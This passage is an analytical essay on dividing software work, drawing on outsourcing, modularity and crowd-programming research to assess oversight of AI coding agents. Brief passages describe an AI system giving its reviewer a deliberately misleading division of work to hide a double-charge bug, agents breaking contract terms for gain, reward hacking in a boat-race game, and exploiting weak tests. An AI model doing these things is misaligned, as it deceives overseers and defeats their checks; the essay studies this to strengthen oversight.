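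Parnas expected good modules to let separate groups work with little need to communicate. A client might also hope that a modular design would let it supervise its vendors less.

The two projects give reason to doubt even the first part. In the storage project, managers assigned each of the 27 main components to a single team, in line with the theory. Yet even for the file where team membership best matched the need to coordinate, fewer than half the pairs of people who needed to coordinate on a typical change were on the same team.

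Congruence within teams also fell substantially over the life of both projects, which Cataldo and Herbsleb took as a sign that the benefits of modularity fade. In an average month, a developer on the storage project had 27.2 coordination needs, 2.9 of them new, while a developer on the car project had 25.8, 5.3 of them new. Some new needs involved people on other teams with whom the developer had shared no work for at least three months. When Cataldo and Herbsleb examined the peaks in the storage project, they found programmers working on core features that touched several components at once.

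This also counts against a strict reading of Conway's law, since the program's structure diverged from the team structure. But Conway wrote about communication, not organisation charts. The 18 developers who made half the changes to the storage system gradually became good at finding the right people through chat and the change tracker, while the others never did. A few people who know whom to ask can apparently keep a program going after its original division no longer fits.

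Cataldo and Herbsleb also cite research in which modular designs led teams to overestimate their independence, which caused more problems at integration. This suggests that a client shouldn't simply supervise less as modules get cleaner. A clean interface gives the client something definite to test, so the client has less reason to watch how a vendor writes the code. But somebody still has to notice when the interface no longer suits the work, and a vendor that sees only its own module can't easily do that.

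Vendors seem to have recognised that clients wanted people nearby. *Tactical Approaches for Alleviating Distance in Global Software Development* (Carmel and Agarwal, 2001) describes a rule of thumb among Indian vendors that 75% of the personnel work took place offshore and 25% onshore, usually at the client's site. The onshore staff were more experienced and explained the client's requirements to the programmers abroad. Vendors used this rule in their marketing as well as to organise work, so the 25% is only a rough guide to how much contact outsourced work needed.

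### Choosing which work to send away

A firm that has records of past changes can use them to decide which work to move to another site. Mockus and Weiss (2001), in *Globalization by Chunking*, proposed searching these records for chunks, which are groups of tightly coupled work items. A chunk that spans several sites is a sign of a coordination problem, and one with few ties to the rest of the software is a candidate for moving.

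If the hotel wants to send one file of its program to an outside team, it can add up how often each file has changed along with the others. The total is 9 for prices, 7 for invoices, 4 for discounts and 2 for reports, so the reports file is the best one to send. The choice could still be wrong if the hotel is about to redesign its reports, because the records cover only past work.

Firms without such records relied on rougher rules. The consultancy Gartner advised clients to distribute work on applications that were relatively isolated and needed little collaboration, or else to formalise the collaboration rigorously. It rated technical support as easier to distribute than maintenance, and maintenance as easier than new development. This was advice, not a measured result, but it agrees with what Carmel and Agarwal saw in firms that used outside vendors and in firms that opened their own centres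 abroad.

Carmel and Agarwal found that firms were moving towards two kinds of arrangement that need little coordination. In one, the foreign site did well-defined jobs such as maintenance or running a help desk. In the other, it took over a whole product, component or release, and so had less need to consult the head office. The hardest work to manage was in between, where two sites shared one unfinished task. Within a few years, one American software company's Indian centre went from doing structured maintenance to producing entire minor releases, such as version 2.1 to 2.2, while the American developers concentrated on version 3.0.

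The first work many companies sent offshore was repairing programs before the year 2000. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so 1900 and 2000 were both stored as 00. Carmel and Agarwal classify the repair as a relatively simple and stable task that required little discussion of requirements. A client could describe the result it wanted in a few lines, hand different programs to different teams, and test a repaired program by setting the computer's clock forward.

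By Parnas's standard, however, these programs were badly divided, because the two-digit year was a decision that one module should have hidden. So much code relied on it that programmers had to search through everything. The work could still be divided among teams because much the same instruction applied wherever a date appeared. But the teams needed some common rules, which the client had to set before dividing the work. If one program reads "30" as 1930 and another reads it as 2030, both may pass their own tests but calculate different ages for the same customer.

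This kind of separability is much less common than modularity, though the two are easy to confuse. A client can hand out hundreds of date repairs because they are nearly identical. To divide the work of building a new program, the client has to know which of its hundreds of different decisions affect one another.

### Who knows enough to divide the work

Clients and managers who divided software successfully usually had an existing system to learn from. Mockus and Weiss needed a system's change records, and the Indian centre took over minor releases of a product that its parent company already sold. Parnas's criterion can be applied without such records, but it requires a list of decisions that are likely to change, and someone who has never worked on a similar program will struggle to write one.

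An overseer may have much less to go on when an AI system both writes a program and proposes how to divide it for review. In the earlier example, an engineer has one day to review a rewrite of an online shop's payments code. If the AI system delivers the 400 files as a single change, the new version's records will show that every file changed together with every other file exactly once. That gives 79,800 pairs of dependent files, all equally strong, so she can't use the records to decide where to divide the review.

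The old program's records would help more, but they can't show a dependency that the rewrite introduced. The shop's double charge comes from a new dependency between the code that sends payment requests and the code that records payments.

The AI system has probably read all 400 files and may well have identified how they depend on one another. But if the engineer accepts its division, she is relying on the system under review to determine which parts she can safely judge separately. A mistaken or deliberately misleading division could hide the double charge by putting the sending code in one subtask and the recording code in another. She could ask a second AI system to divide the same work and look closely at where the two divisions differ, although similar systems may miss the same dependency.

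Developers on the storage project could make up for a poor division by talking to one another. Workers in Ought's version of factored cognition can't, because they contribute without knowing the larger task. By Cataldo and Herbsleb's measure, no pair of workers coordinates. The scheme is therefore safe only if no pair needs to, or if the person who divides the work notices every dependency and tells each worker what they need to know. That person has to do the job of the storage project's 18 busiest developers, without their years of experience with the program.

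Parnas's table suggests a test that doesn't require the engineer to understand the whole program. She can think of a plausible new feature, have another AI system add it to a copy of the code, and see which modules it had to change. For example, letting customers pay in instalments means sending several payment requests for one order, which would probably require changes to both the sending code and the recording code. If so, she should have someone review those two together. A client paying programmers by the hour could rarely afford to build features just to test a division, but an AI system can build them cheaply enough for her to try dozens.

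## Experiments with small, self-contained programming tasks

Developers in an ordinary company can read the rest of a program and ask colleagues about it. The factored cognition hypothesis is that people or machines can do hard work without this, with each seeing only a small piece. A few experiments have tested the hypothesis with volunteers or recruits who worked for minutes or hours. Their conditions match none of the three settings that supply most evidence on remote software work, though freelancers doing small jobs for strangers come closest.

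### Programming in relay

From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers solve problems in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes, leaving code in a shared editor and notes in a shared document, then handed over to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some insight and a short program. One simple problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The website checks answers automatically, so nobody had to judge whether a chain of players had succeeded.

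In total, 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked on them for a combined 48 hours and solved four. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem, so 48 hours would be enough for at least 32 problems. This comparison puts the relay at a disadvantage, though, because 15 of the 40 chains had five players or fewer and so lasted 50 minutes at most.

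The longest chain had 41 players, who worked on a problem about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. The program kept a record of which digits it had seen in each number, but one line marked the first digit as unseen, so it would have rejected 9876543210, the smallest number that qualifies, because the 9 appears only at the start. The bug was still there when the last player stopped, after almost seven hours of work in total. Ought thought the bug had probably contributed to the chain's failure.

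To find a bug like this, a player has to understand both the problem and the program's approach to solving it, which could easily take the whole ten minutes. One player sometimes opened a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and needed an entire turn to read it. That player made the most progress when somebody had left a specific task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which requires no knowledge of the larger problem.

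Checking the 41-player program could have been a job of this kind. Exactly one ten-digit number qualifies, so the program should have counted one when restricted to ten digits. With the bug, it would apparently have counted none. A player could have run that check without understanding the code.

Ought concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient for these problems than working alone. The players had little practice at dividing problems, few of the chains were long, and Ought did not run a rigorous comparison with solo programmers. It also couldn't tell whether the apparent inefficiency came from the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software.

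### Microtasks with the division already made

In *A controlled experiment on the impact of microtasking on programming*, Aghayi and LaToza (2022) got much better results from tasks almost as short. They recruited 28 developers to write part of the software behind an online shop. Fourteen worked alone with their usual tools. The other fourteen formed two crowds of seven and did microtasks limited to 15 minutes each. Everyone had 205 minutes for programming.

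A crowd member saw one function (a named piece of code that does one job) at a time, with a description of everything it should do. The member chose one behaviour the function still lacked, wrote a unit test (a small automatic check) for it, and then wrote the code. Other members reviewed the result and rejected it in 89 of 224 reviews.

| Measure (average) | Solo developers | Crowds of seven |
|---|---|---|
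| Time until first line of code | 52 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Time until first finished task | 164 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Working behaviours per session, out of 39 | 5.28 | 29.5 |
| Working behaviours per person per hour | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Code quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The crowds had seven times as many people and worked 5.76 times as fast, by Aghayi and LaToza's calculation (the averages in the table give 5.6). Productivity per person fell by a factor of 1.3. The difference in code quality was not statistically significant, but only two of the sixteen programs that reviewers rated came from crowds.

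The fall in onboarding time from 164 minutes to 44 overstates the benefit of microtasks, because the first tasks were much smaller. A first microtask produced about seven lines of code, compared with 51 for a solo developer's first task. The time until the first line of code fell only from 52 minutes to 39.

Some of the saving probably came from hiding code that the crowds did not need to see. Both groups stored data by calling a small set of ready-made functions. The solo developers could also read the code inside these functions, and some spent a long time studying the database behind them, although they did not need to. The crowds could not see this code, so hiding the inside of a module, as Parnas recommended, also stopped them from wasting time on it.

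The crowds wasted time in other ways. Only 54% of the code they submitted remained at the end of the session, because other members rewrote or deleted the rest. They also wrote hundreds of lines of tests, while the fourteen solo developers wrote one unit test in total.

The main reservation about these results is that Aghayi and LaToza divided the work themselves and did not count that effort. They chose the nine services the shop's software should offer and described each in detail. Both groups received these descriptions, but the crowds also received each function's signature, meaning its name, its inputs and the result it returns.

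In an industrial project that Aghayi and LaToza cite, a designer and an engineer spent two weeks analysing requirements and preparing the design, and six crowd workers then built a web application over four weeks. If everyone worked full time, that is four person-weeks of preparation for 24 of programming. A conventional project needs some of that design work too, so it is unknown how much extra work came from dividing the project into microtasks.

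The experiment also compared seven people with one person, not with an ordinary team of seven. So it shows that seven strangers can work on a well-prepared program without seriously hindering each other, but not that microtasks suit them better than ordinary teamwork.

### Why the relay did so much worse

The relay players worked ten minutes at a time and had to divide their problems themselves. Much of the difficulty of a Project Euler problem is finding an approach, and nobody can list the steps until someone has found one. Aghayi and LaToza chose an online shop because developers would already know what such software does, and decided on its parts before anyone started.

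They had also fixed the interfaces, so a crowd member could call another function by its signature while somebody else was still writing its body. A relay player inherited whatever code the last player had left, with no boundaries to show which parts were safe to ignore.

Finally, every new behaviour in the microtask experiment came with a test, and another member could review it. In the relay, players could learn from Project Euler that their final answer was wrong, but not which line had caused the error.

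The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each of these things mattered. Crowd members could also ask one another questions, and each worked on about 32 microtasks. With only nine services to build, they probably worked on the same ones repeatedly, so their tasks may have been less self-contained than they were designed to be.

The engineer reviewing the shop's payments code is more like the relay players, since she would have to learn a lot about the program to write the kind of descriptions the crowds worked from.

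### Judging one step of an argument

The relay and microtask experiments tested whether people can do work in small pieces, but an overseer has to judge that work. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people can judge an argument when each person sees only one step.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. Either way, the expert then argued for the claim using smaller claims and quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that counted against it. The judges never saw the review. One judge might see a smaller claim with its quotations and rate how likely it was to be true, while another saw only the smaller claims and judged whether they established the main one. At least four people judged each step, and Ought rejected the main claim if their combined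 rating for any step was too low.

Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 of them true. Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. When they judged the full arguments step by step, they classified 69% of the claims correctly. They accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. An overseer with this record would rarely release faulty work but would send back more than half of the sound work.

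Even this result is probably too favourable, because Ought chose the cut-off for a low rating after seeing the data. With a different cut-off, the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones, which is only slightly better than guessing. Simpler arguments, which went straight from quotations to the main claim, reached 65% with their own best cut-off, so the extra level of division made no clear difference.

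Nine false claims got through under the less favourable cut-off. Ought found that in eight of them, the judges had not noticed that an important piece of evidence was missing. One was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", which fits teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The signs of this were scattered through the review, and the opposing expert could answer only with short quotations, so the judges had little reason to object.

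The missing duplicate check in the shop's payments code would be just as easy to overlook.

Judges wrongly rejected twelve true claims. Eight of these rejections were at least partly due to mistakes by the experts who prepared the claims and arguments. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect to fit into a small argument. For example, one reviewer showed approval of a film over a whole paragraph, but no single sentence said much about the film's quality. Better preparation would reduce the experts' mistakes, but evidence spread thinly over a long text may still be hard to split into small arguments.

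The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps. Ought's staff, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote the claims and arguments. The reviews were only about a page long. Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps.

### Teams of AI coding agents

AI companies now sell coding agents, AI systems that can read and edit a program's files and run the result. Christiano and colleagues expected copies of an AI system to be easier to coordinate than a human team, but early attempts were not encouraging. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,642 records from seven systems of cooperating agents and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. They identified 14 kinds of failure, caused by the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, or poor checking of the result.

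Those systems ran on models such as GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that the agents in those systems shared a coordinator and a workspace, and that other failures arise only when agents serve different people and keep their information private. Two vendors with the same client are often in that position.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 jobs on open-source programs. Each agent added one feature in its own copy of the program and could message the other. The researchers then merged the copies and tested both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of jobs, about half the rate of a single agent that added both features.

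In a small trial with 46 jobs, the success rate fell further with more agents, from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline was inevitable if each agent added another feature that had to work, but independent failures would have lowered the rate only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but carried on as if the partner weren't doing it. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26% the two had not exchanged the information they needed. Messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed which lines each would edit but never discussed what values the code should use.

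Newer agents have the same trouble. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs of requests that might come from two people who don't know of each other. In some pairs, the obvious ways to meet the two requests conflict, but a programmer who knows about both requests can satisfy them. In the others, the new pieces of code have to work together, so they need a common interface. The table shows how often the final program met both requests.

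| Arrangement | Clashing requests | Requests needing a common interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both | 62% | 86% |
| One agent knows both and delegates each to a separate agent | 58% | 77% |
| One agent starts from the other's finished work | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents work at once and can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

In 58% of the cases where agents working at the same time failed on clashing requests, each half passed its own tests, but no way of merging the halves passed both sets. Letting unaware agents run their own tests as they worked raised their success on these requests only to 38%, while a single agent with all the tests reached 98%. Tests for each piece may well have helped the microtask crowds, but even good tests of each piece are not enough without interfaces fixed beforehand, which the crowds also had.

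Messages helped little here too, though the agents usually discussed the right part of the code. Agents sent messages early, but they left about a third of the messages they received unread and read only 21–23% before starting to edit.

The researchers deliberately chose pairs of requests that need coordination, so these figures don't show how often parallel agents fail on ordinary work. The delegation row matters most for oversight by decomposition, because in that setup one agent knows the whole job before dividing it. With Claude Opus 4.8, delegation scored four percentage points lower than a single agent on clashing requests, a difference of only two pairs out of 50. With three less expensive open models, however, delegation lowered average success from 60% to 46% on clashing requests and from 72% to 59% on the others. Evidently, an agent that knows the whole job may still fail to tell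 the others what they need to know.

### Dividing a whole program among agents

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, studied delegation on larger jobs. Agents had to build entire programs without seeing the tests that would score them. The researchers compared a single agent that did everything with a main agent that could give parts of the job to subagents, which were separate agents with their own conversations, and then combine their work.

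On randomly chosen programs, subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better.

The benefit of dividing the work among subagents was larger on hard programs, averaging 8.8 points with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to recreate an existing program that they could run but whose code they couldn't read. When Lyu and colleagues added one sentence telling a single agent to try out the program thoroughly before writing anything, it gained 6.7 points without subagents. Much of the benefit of dividing the work therefore seems to have come from extra checking. This is less certain because the median gains were 4.9 points with subagents and 1.3 with the added sentence.

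The average gain from subagents on hard programs fell to 2.8 points with the later GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks more of its own work unprompted. Developers may soon have little reason to divide programming among agents just to get better programs. An overseer may still want the work divided because she can't judge it all at once, even though dividing it would cost more and improve the program only slightly.

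Lyu and colleagues also ran something close to Ought's relay. Every three hours, they cleared an agent's conversation and had it continue from the code it had written. In all six comparisons, the cleared agent was ahead of an uninterrupted one over the next hour, though their final scores were usually close. The final scores clearly differed in only one comparison, where the uninterrupted agent spent an hour checking only how the program coloured code, the single unfinished item in its notes. The cleared agent read the manual, tried other features and found faults in them. A worker who doesn't know a job's history can evidently help when the work is stuck, provided there is time to read the existing work. Ought's players had only ten minutes to read and work.

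The subagents' programs sometimes failed where their parts met. In one trial, the main agent wrote the core of an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for the language Lua. It gave each of Lua's nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, and no agent had provided it. Of the 76 tests that only the version written by a single agent passed, 69 depended on that access. This was only one run, but it shows how people or agents could each do their assigned part and still leave out something that nobody was assigned.

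A main agent can also damage sound parts after combining them. While building a compiler for the Solidity language, one main agent added an error check that rejected any quoted text followed by a line break. Every line that imports another file ends that way, so the compiler stopped accepting programs with imports. The agent then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, and found nothing wrong, so an overseer who relied on those results would have accepted the broken compiler.

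## Specifying the work in advance

The microtask crowds did well partly because Aghayi and LaToza had already described every function for them. A client who orders software has to write a similar description for a stranger, usually before anyone has built anything, and the description always leaves something out.

People often discover what they need only by using the software. A warehouse manager may ask for a list of late orders, get exactly that, and realise within a week that the list is useless without the customers' phone numbers. Writing the specification more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the manager didn't yet know the phone numbers were needed.

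Other needs never get written down because they are tacit, meaning that the people who know them have stopped noticing them. For example, a clerk who has handled refunds for fifteen years might give one large customer credit instead of cash and no longer think of this as a rule.

Writing everything down also takes too long. Suppose a shop can think of 200 unusual things that might happen during a payment, and needs an hour to decide and describe what the software should do about each. That is five weeks of work, and most of the 200 will never happen. At some point it takes less time to deal with the remaining cases as they come up.

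### Two orders to one vendor

Suppose an online shop gives a vendor two jobs: change the years in its order database from two digits to four, and "make checkout easier".

| | Date repair | "Make checkout easier" |
|---|---|---|
| What the order must state | Which files to convert, which century each two-digit year belongs to, what to do with blank dates, which outside systems still expect two digits | Which customers struggle and where, what counts as easier, which checks and notices must stay |
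| What a literal vendor could deliver | A customer born in 2028, and a payment file that the bank's computer can't read | A checkout without the page where customers confirm their address |

Both deliveries meet the order as written. But the shop can foresee most of the ways a date repair might go wrong, because earlier repairs went wrong in the same ways. Once the shop adds four or five rules to the order, the vendor can probably finish the job without another conversation.

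The checkout request is harder to fix. Removing the address page saves a click but sends more parcels to the wrong address. The shop might instead ask the vendor to raise the share of customers who complete their purchase from 60% to 70%. The vendor could then hide the delivery charge until after payment. If the shop forbids that too, it still has to anticipate the vendor's next trick. It would learn more by having the vendor build a rough version and watching ten customers use it, but then work starts before anyone can say what the finished product is.

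### Who pays for a gap

Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on a specification and a price for delivering it. If the date repair takes 80 hours longer than the vendor expected, the vendor bears the cost. But if the shop forgot to mention refunds, it has to make a change request. The shop describes what it wants, the vendor quotes a price and a new delivery date, and the shop accepts, bargains or gives up. By then the shop can't easily take the job elsewhere, so the vendor can ask for more than it would have bid at the start.

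Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for the hours worked and the vendor's other costs, plus a profit. The shop can add refunds by asking for them. At $60 an hour, it pays $4,800 for 80 hours of work on refunds, but it pays the same amount if the vendor wastes 80 hours on the date repair.

A fixed price suits work that the client can describe well, and hourly payment suits work it can't. The choice also depends on how much the client trusts the vendor.

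Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss (2013), in *Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services*, analysed 270 contracts that one large international bank signed with outside vendors between 2000 and 2003. A third were neither ordinary fixed-price nor ordinary time-and-materials contracts.

| Contract | Number | Average price | Vendor's earlier contracts with the bank (average total) |
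|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, no changes to the specification | 42 | $170,000 | $0.4 million |
| Fixed price, with a procedure for changes | 139 | $284,000 | $4.6 million |
| Mixed | 32 | $632,000 | $5.8 million |
| Time and materials, with a price cap | 14 | $321,000 | $3.7 million |
| Time and materials, no cap | 43 | $324,000 | $7.1 million |

The contracts in the first row are unusual because they ruled out any change to the specification, so a vendor couldn't bid low and make its money on changes later. The bank used them for short, cheap jobs that it could describe almost completely, such as an electronic archive, and mostly with vendors it hardly knew. About two-thirds of these vendors were foreign, compared with about one in seven of those with ordinary fixed-price contracts. But if the bank had forgotten something, it had no agreed way to add it.

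A mixed contract would suit the checkout job. The client typically pays by the hour while the vendor works out the specification and design, then pays a fixed price for programming and testing.

Fink and colleagues ranked the five contract types by how much the two sides had settled in advance. Larger projects and vendors with more past business tended to get looser contracts, even after accounting for the vendor's size and age. The factors they measured explained about a third of the variation. The researchers had only the contracts, so they inferred a project's uncertainty from its price and length and couldn't ask managers for their reasons. The data also don't cover which of the bank's contract choices led to better software.

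### What it costs to explain the work

The contract price rarely includes what a client spends on a specification. Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs Between Software Projects Offshored to India*, studied these costs in six projects that a large German bank had hired Indian vendors to do. They counted everything the bank spent beyond its payments to the vendors, including the time its staff spent writing specifications, explaining the business, and coordinating and checking the work.

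The bank had never recorded those hours, so Dibbern and colleagues interviewed 27 people from both sides and used their answers to rate each project's extra costs. The results are therefore rankings, not amounts of money.

| Project | Knowledge of the bank needed | Extra costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the current-account system | High | High |
| Build a billing system for corporate customers | High | High |
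| Maintain an old payments platform | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Maintain a heavily customised payments package | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Maintain two systems for corporate customers | Medium | Low |
| Build a web portal for financial information | Low to medium | Low to medium |

The most expensive projects were those in which the vendor had to understand things specific to the bank. The current-account project replaced two systems that the bank's own programmers had built over almost 30 years. The old code contained business rules that even the department relying on them no longer knew about, and the documentation was enormous but still had gaps. The bank had planned for the vendor to do 60% of the work, but the vendor did only 30%. Some of the bank's staff flew to India to help with testing.

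On the old payments platform, a project manager guessed that 60% of the necessary knowledge was written down and the rest was in people's heads. Building the web portal required little of this kind of knowledge, since a competent programmer anywhere knows roughly how such a site works.

The vendors' staff mattered too. Many came straight from university, and when one left, the bank had to explain everything again to a replacement. The cheapest project had a team leader who already knew the bank's systems from an earlier job. It was also the only project on a time-and-materials contract, and the only one whose quality did not disappoint the bank. Six projects are too few to tell whether the contract contributed to these results.

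Several German managers complained that the vendors' programmers carried out specifications without questioning them, and blamed Indian culture. One vendor denied that culture was ever a problem, and Dibbern and colleagues warn that their own German background could have biased them. Inexperience might explain the lack of questions equally well, because a beginner may not know what to ask. The bank's remedy was sensible whatever the cause. It had the vendor's staff explain the requirements back to it, which revealed misunderstandings that asking "any questions?" had not.

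Dibbern and colleagues had expected some of the extra cost to come from guarding against dishonest vendors. They found little sign of this, apart from vendors moving good people to other clients. Most of the extra cost came from helping people who were willing but didn't know enough. An AI system could be just as expensive to brief, even if its intentions were entirely good.

### Incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards

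*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this problem with designing rewards for AI systems. In economics, a complete contingent contract is an enforceable agreement that fixes what the agent will receive for every action in every possible situation. It would align the agent perfectly with the client, but nobody can write one, for much the same reasons that nobody can write a complete specification. A reward function likewise assigns a value to every action in every situation, and its designers can't think of every situation either. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race.

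Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that developers should treat misspecified rewards as routine and design for them. They take from economics the lesson that rewarding the measurable part of a job can damage the rest. An auto repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to invent faults. It may therefore be better to reward a measurable goal only weakly, or not at all. Similarly, the online shop would be unwise to pay its vendor a bonus for every extra completed purchase.

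Their main argument is about gaps in a contract or reward. Suppose a robot is rewarded for moving boxes across a room, and a vase is in its path. The reward doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks it over. A person whose contract didn't cover vases either would walk around it. People read contracts as including implied terms from custom and law, and they expect some kind of penalty for ignoring those terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need a similar ability to work out what a community would condemn.

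The comparison with outsourcing explains well why specifications have gaps, but what fills those gaps for a human vendor may not work for an AI system.

Shared norms carry over best to AI. The robot in the example had only its reward to guide it, whereas current AI models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal article, argues that these models are very good at working out what the parties to a human contract left unsaid. But a model that has learned a norm may not follow it, and some AI systems exploit badly written tests when they could do the job properly. A model also can't work out from general norms how a particular German bank calculates its charges.

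Contract law carries over badly to AI systems. If a vendor destroys a client's database, a court can decide what the contract implied and order the vendor to pay. An AI system has no money to take, although a court may be able to hold the company behind it liable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubted that outside penalties would transfer. They had more hope for an equivalent of guilt or shame, in which the system counts predicted public disapproval against an action.

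The wish for repeat business may not carry over to AI agents at all. A vendor that has sold the bank $7 million of software has a good reason not to exploit a gap worth $10,000. The economists Banerjee and Duflo have studied how reputation affects contracts in India's software industry. But an AI agent typically exists for only one task, as *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out, so a client can't usefully punish it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), AI agents that negotiated and carried out contracts left out contingencies they could have covered and broke terms when doing so benefited them.

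The company that sells the AI system wants repeat business and can retrain a system that annoys its customers. So commercial pressure still has some effect on the system, but through another reward that is also incomplete.

### Specifications for coding agents

Since 2025, many developers have gone back to writing specifications because coding agents can read them. In spec-driven development, a developer and an agent work out a written specification before the agent writes code. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) distinguishes three versions. A spec-first team writes the specification to guide the first build and may then let it go out of date. A spec-anchored team keeps it up to date and uses tests to check that the code still matches it. In spec-as-source development, people edit only the specification, and an AI system generates the code from it. *Trust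 the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), an IBM Research case study in online banking, proposes that people needn't read the generated code line by line.

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, online discussions and 266 popular code repositories. Toolmakers mostly advise developers to specify what the software should do and leave out how to build it, but an AI model used to classify a sample of the specifications found technical detail in 77.6% of them. Some developers had added it because they doubted the agent's ability, others to supply information about the company's internal systems that the agent couldn't have had. Such detail goes out of date whenever someone reorganises the code.

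Agents wrote most of the drafts, and most of the tools' users read the drafts only in part or had another agent review them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three, and every test will pass. The online shop's engineer would then have a specification that agrees with the code even where the agent misunderstood checkout.

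Most interviewees thought specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team reported that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and took about twice as long, and said, "We couldn't prove it improved the code."

Writing a specification may help mainly by making people decide what they want. Several practitioners said that reading an agent's draft showed them what they hadn't yet decided, much as the German bank learned from hearing its requirements explained back. Their intentions still kept changing as they built. Such changes are easier to make with a coding agent than with a vendor, because the client pays by use, as in a time-and-materials contract, and doesn't have to negotiate each change.

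Experiments give a rough idea of which gaps in a specification do the most harm. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks with missing or vague information. The agents completed the fewest tasks when the goal was unclear, and came closest to their normal completion rate when only a constraint was unclear. Every kind of gap made them use more tokens. Agents often don't notice that information is missing. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) reports that they tend to fill gaps with their own assumptions, and that one team writes "must" because its agent may treat "should" as optional.

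Parts of a specification can also be written as checks that a computer runs. The agents in *CodeSpec* (2026) worked from such specifications and passed 49.9% of the tests on 200 programming tasks, while four other coding agents using the same model passed 37.1% to 46.1%. The *CodeSpec* agents still completed only 28 of the tasks.

Adding detail to a specification can make the work worse. In *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026), one rule for converting a database came with an example. The rule changed little, since most of the programs would have followed it anyway, but the example led to ten invalid declarations. There were none without it.

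### Does better AI need better specifications?

Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, argue that AI depends more on good specifications from people as it gets better at writing software. They say a human programmer may question a contradictory requirement, while an AI system may turn it into plausible code. They also warn of "specification overfitting", in which software meets every requirement in the specification but doesn't solve the client's problem, like the checkout without its address page.

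Their article is an argument, not an experiment, and part of it seems too strong. Agents don't always accept requirements without question, since Agarwal and colleagues found that practitioners valued the questions their agents asked. Sirqueira and Faciroli also cite a test in which AI models judged compliance with regulations, first from single sentences and then from whole paragraphs. GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 41% to 81%, and the weaker GPT-3.5's from 30% to 63%. The stronger model gained slightly more, but this is weak evidence for a general rule.

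It is easier to defend the more modest claim that bad specifications will cause a larger share of faults if AI mainly reduces programming faults. Suppose a project has 70 faults from bad programming and 30 from a bad specification. If AI eliminates nine-tenths of the programming faults and none of the others, 37 faults remain, and 81% of them come from the specification. The software is much better, but the client now has more reason to work on the specification than on anything else.

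### Checking decisions instead of code

If agents write more code than people can read, people might check something shorter. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, proposes that people verify a project's recorded decisions and contracts, and that automatic checks compare each code change with them. A contract here is a guarantee about what one part of a system provides to another, such as which unit a price is in.

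Gholinejad supports the proposal with a simple model. Agents make r changes a day, and each change relies on k recorded facts, each of which has a chance s of being out of date. People review a share ρ of the changes and catch a problem with probability d. The number of changes a day that rest on outdated facts and escape review is

r × [1 − (1 − s)^k] × (1 − ρ × d).

Say that each change relies on five facts, 5% of facts are out of date, and reviewers catch 80% of the problems in what they read. If agents make ten changes a day and people can read all ten, about one bad change escapes every two days. If agents make 100 changes and people still read ten, about 21 escape every day. Ten times the output has produced 46 times as many escapes. (Not all of them will do harm, since an outdated fact may not matter to the change.)

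Facts about a project seem to go out of date. Gholinejad looked at 452 of the most popular public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that almost half had a file of instructions for coding agents. In the typical instruction file that named other files or folders, between 9.5% and 22% of those names referred to something that did not exist.

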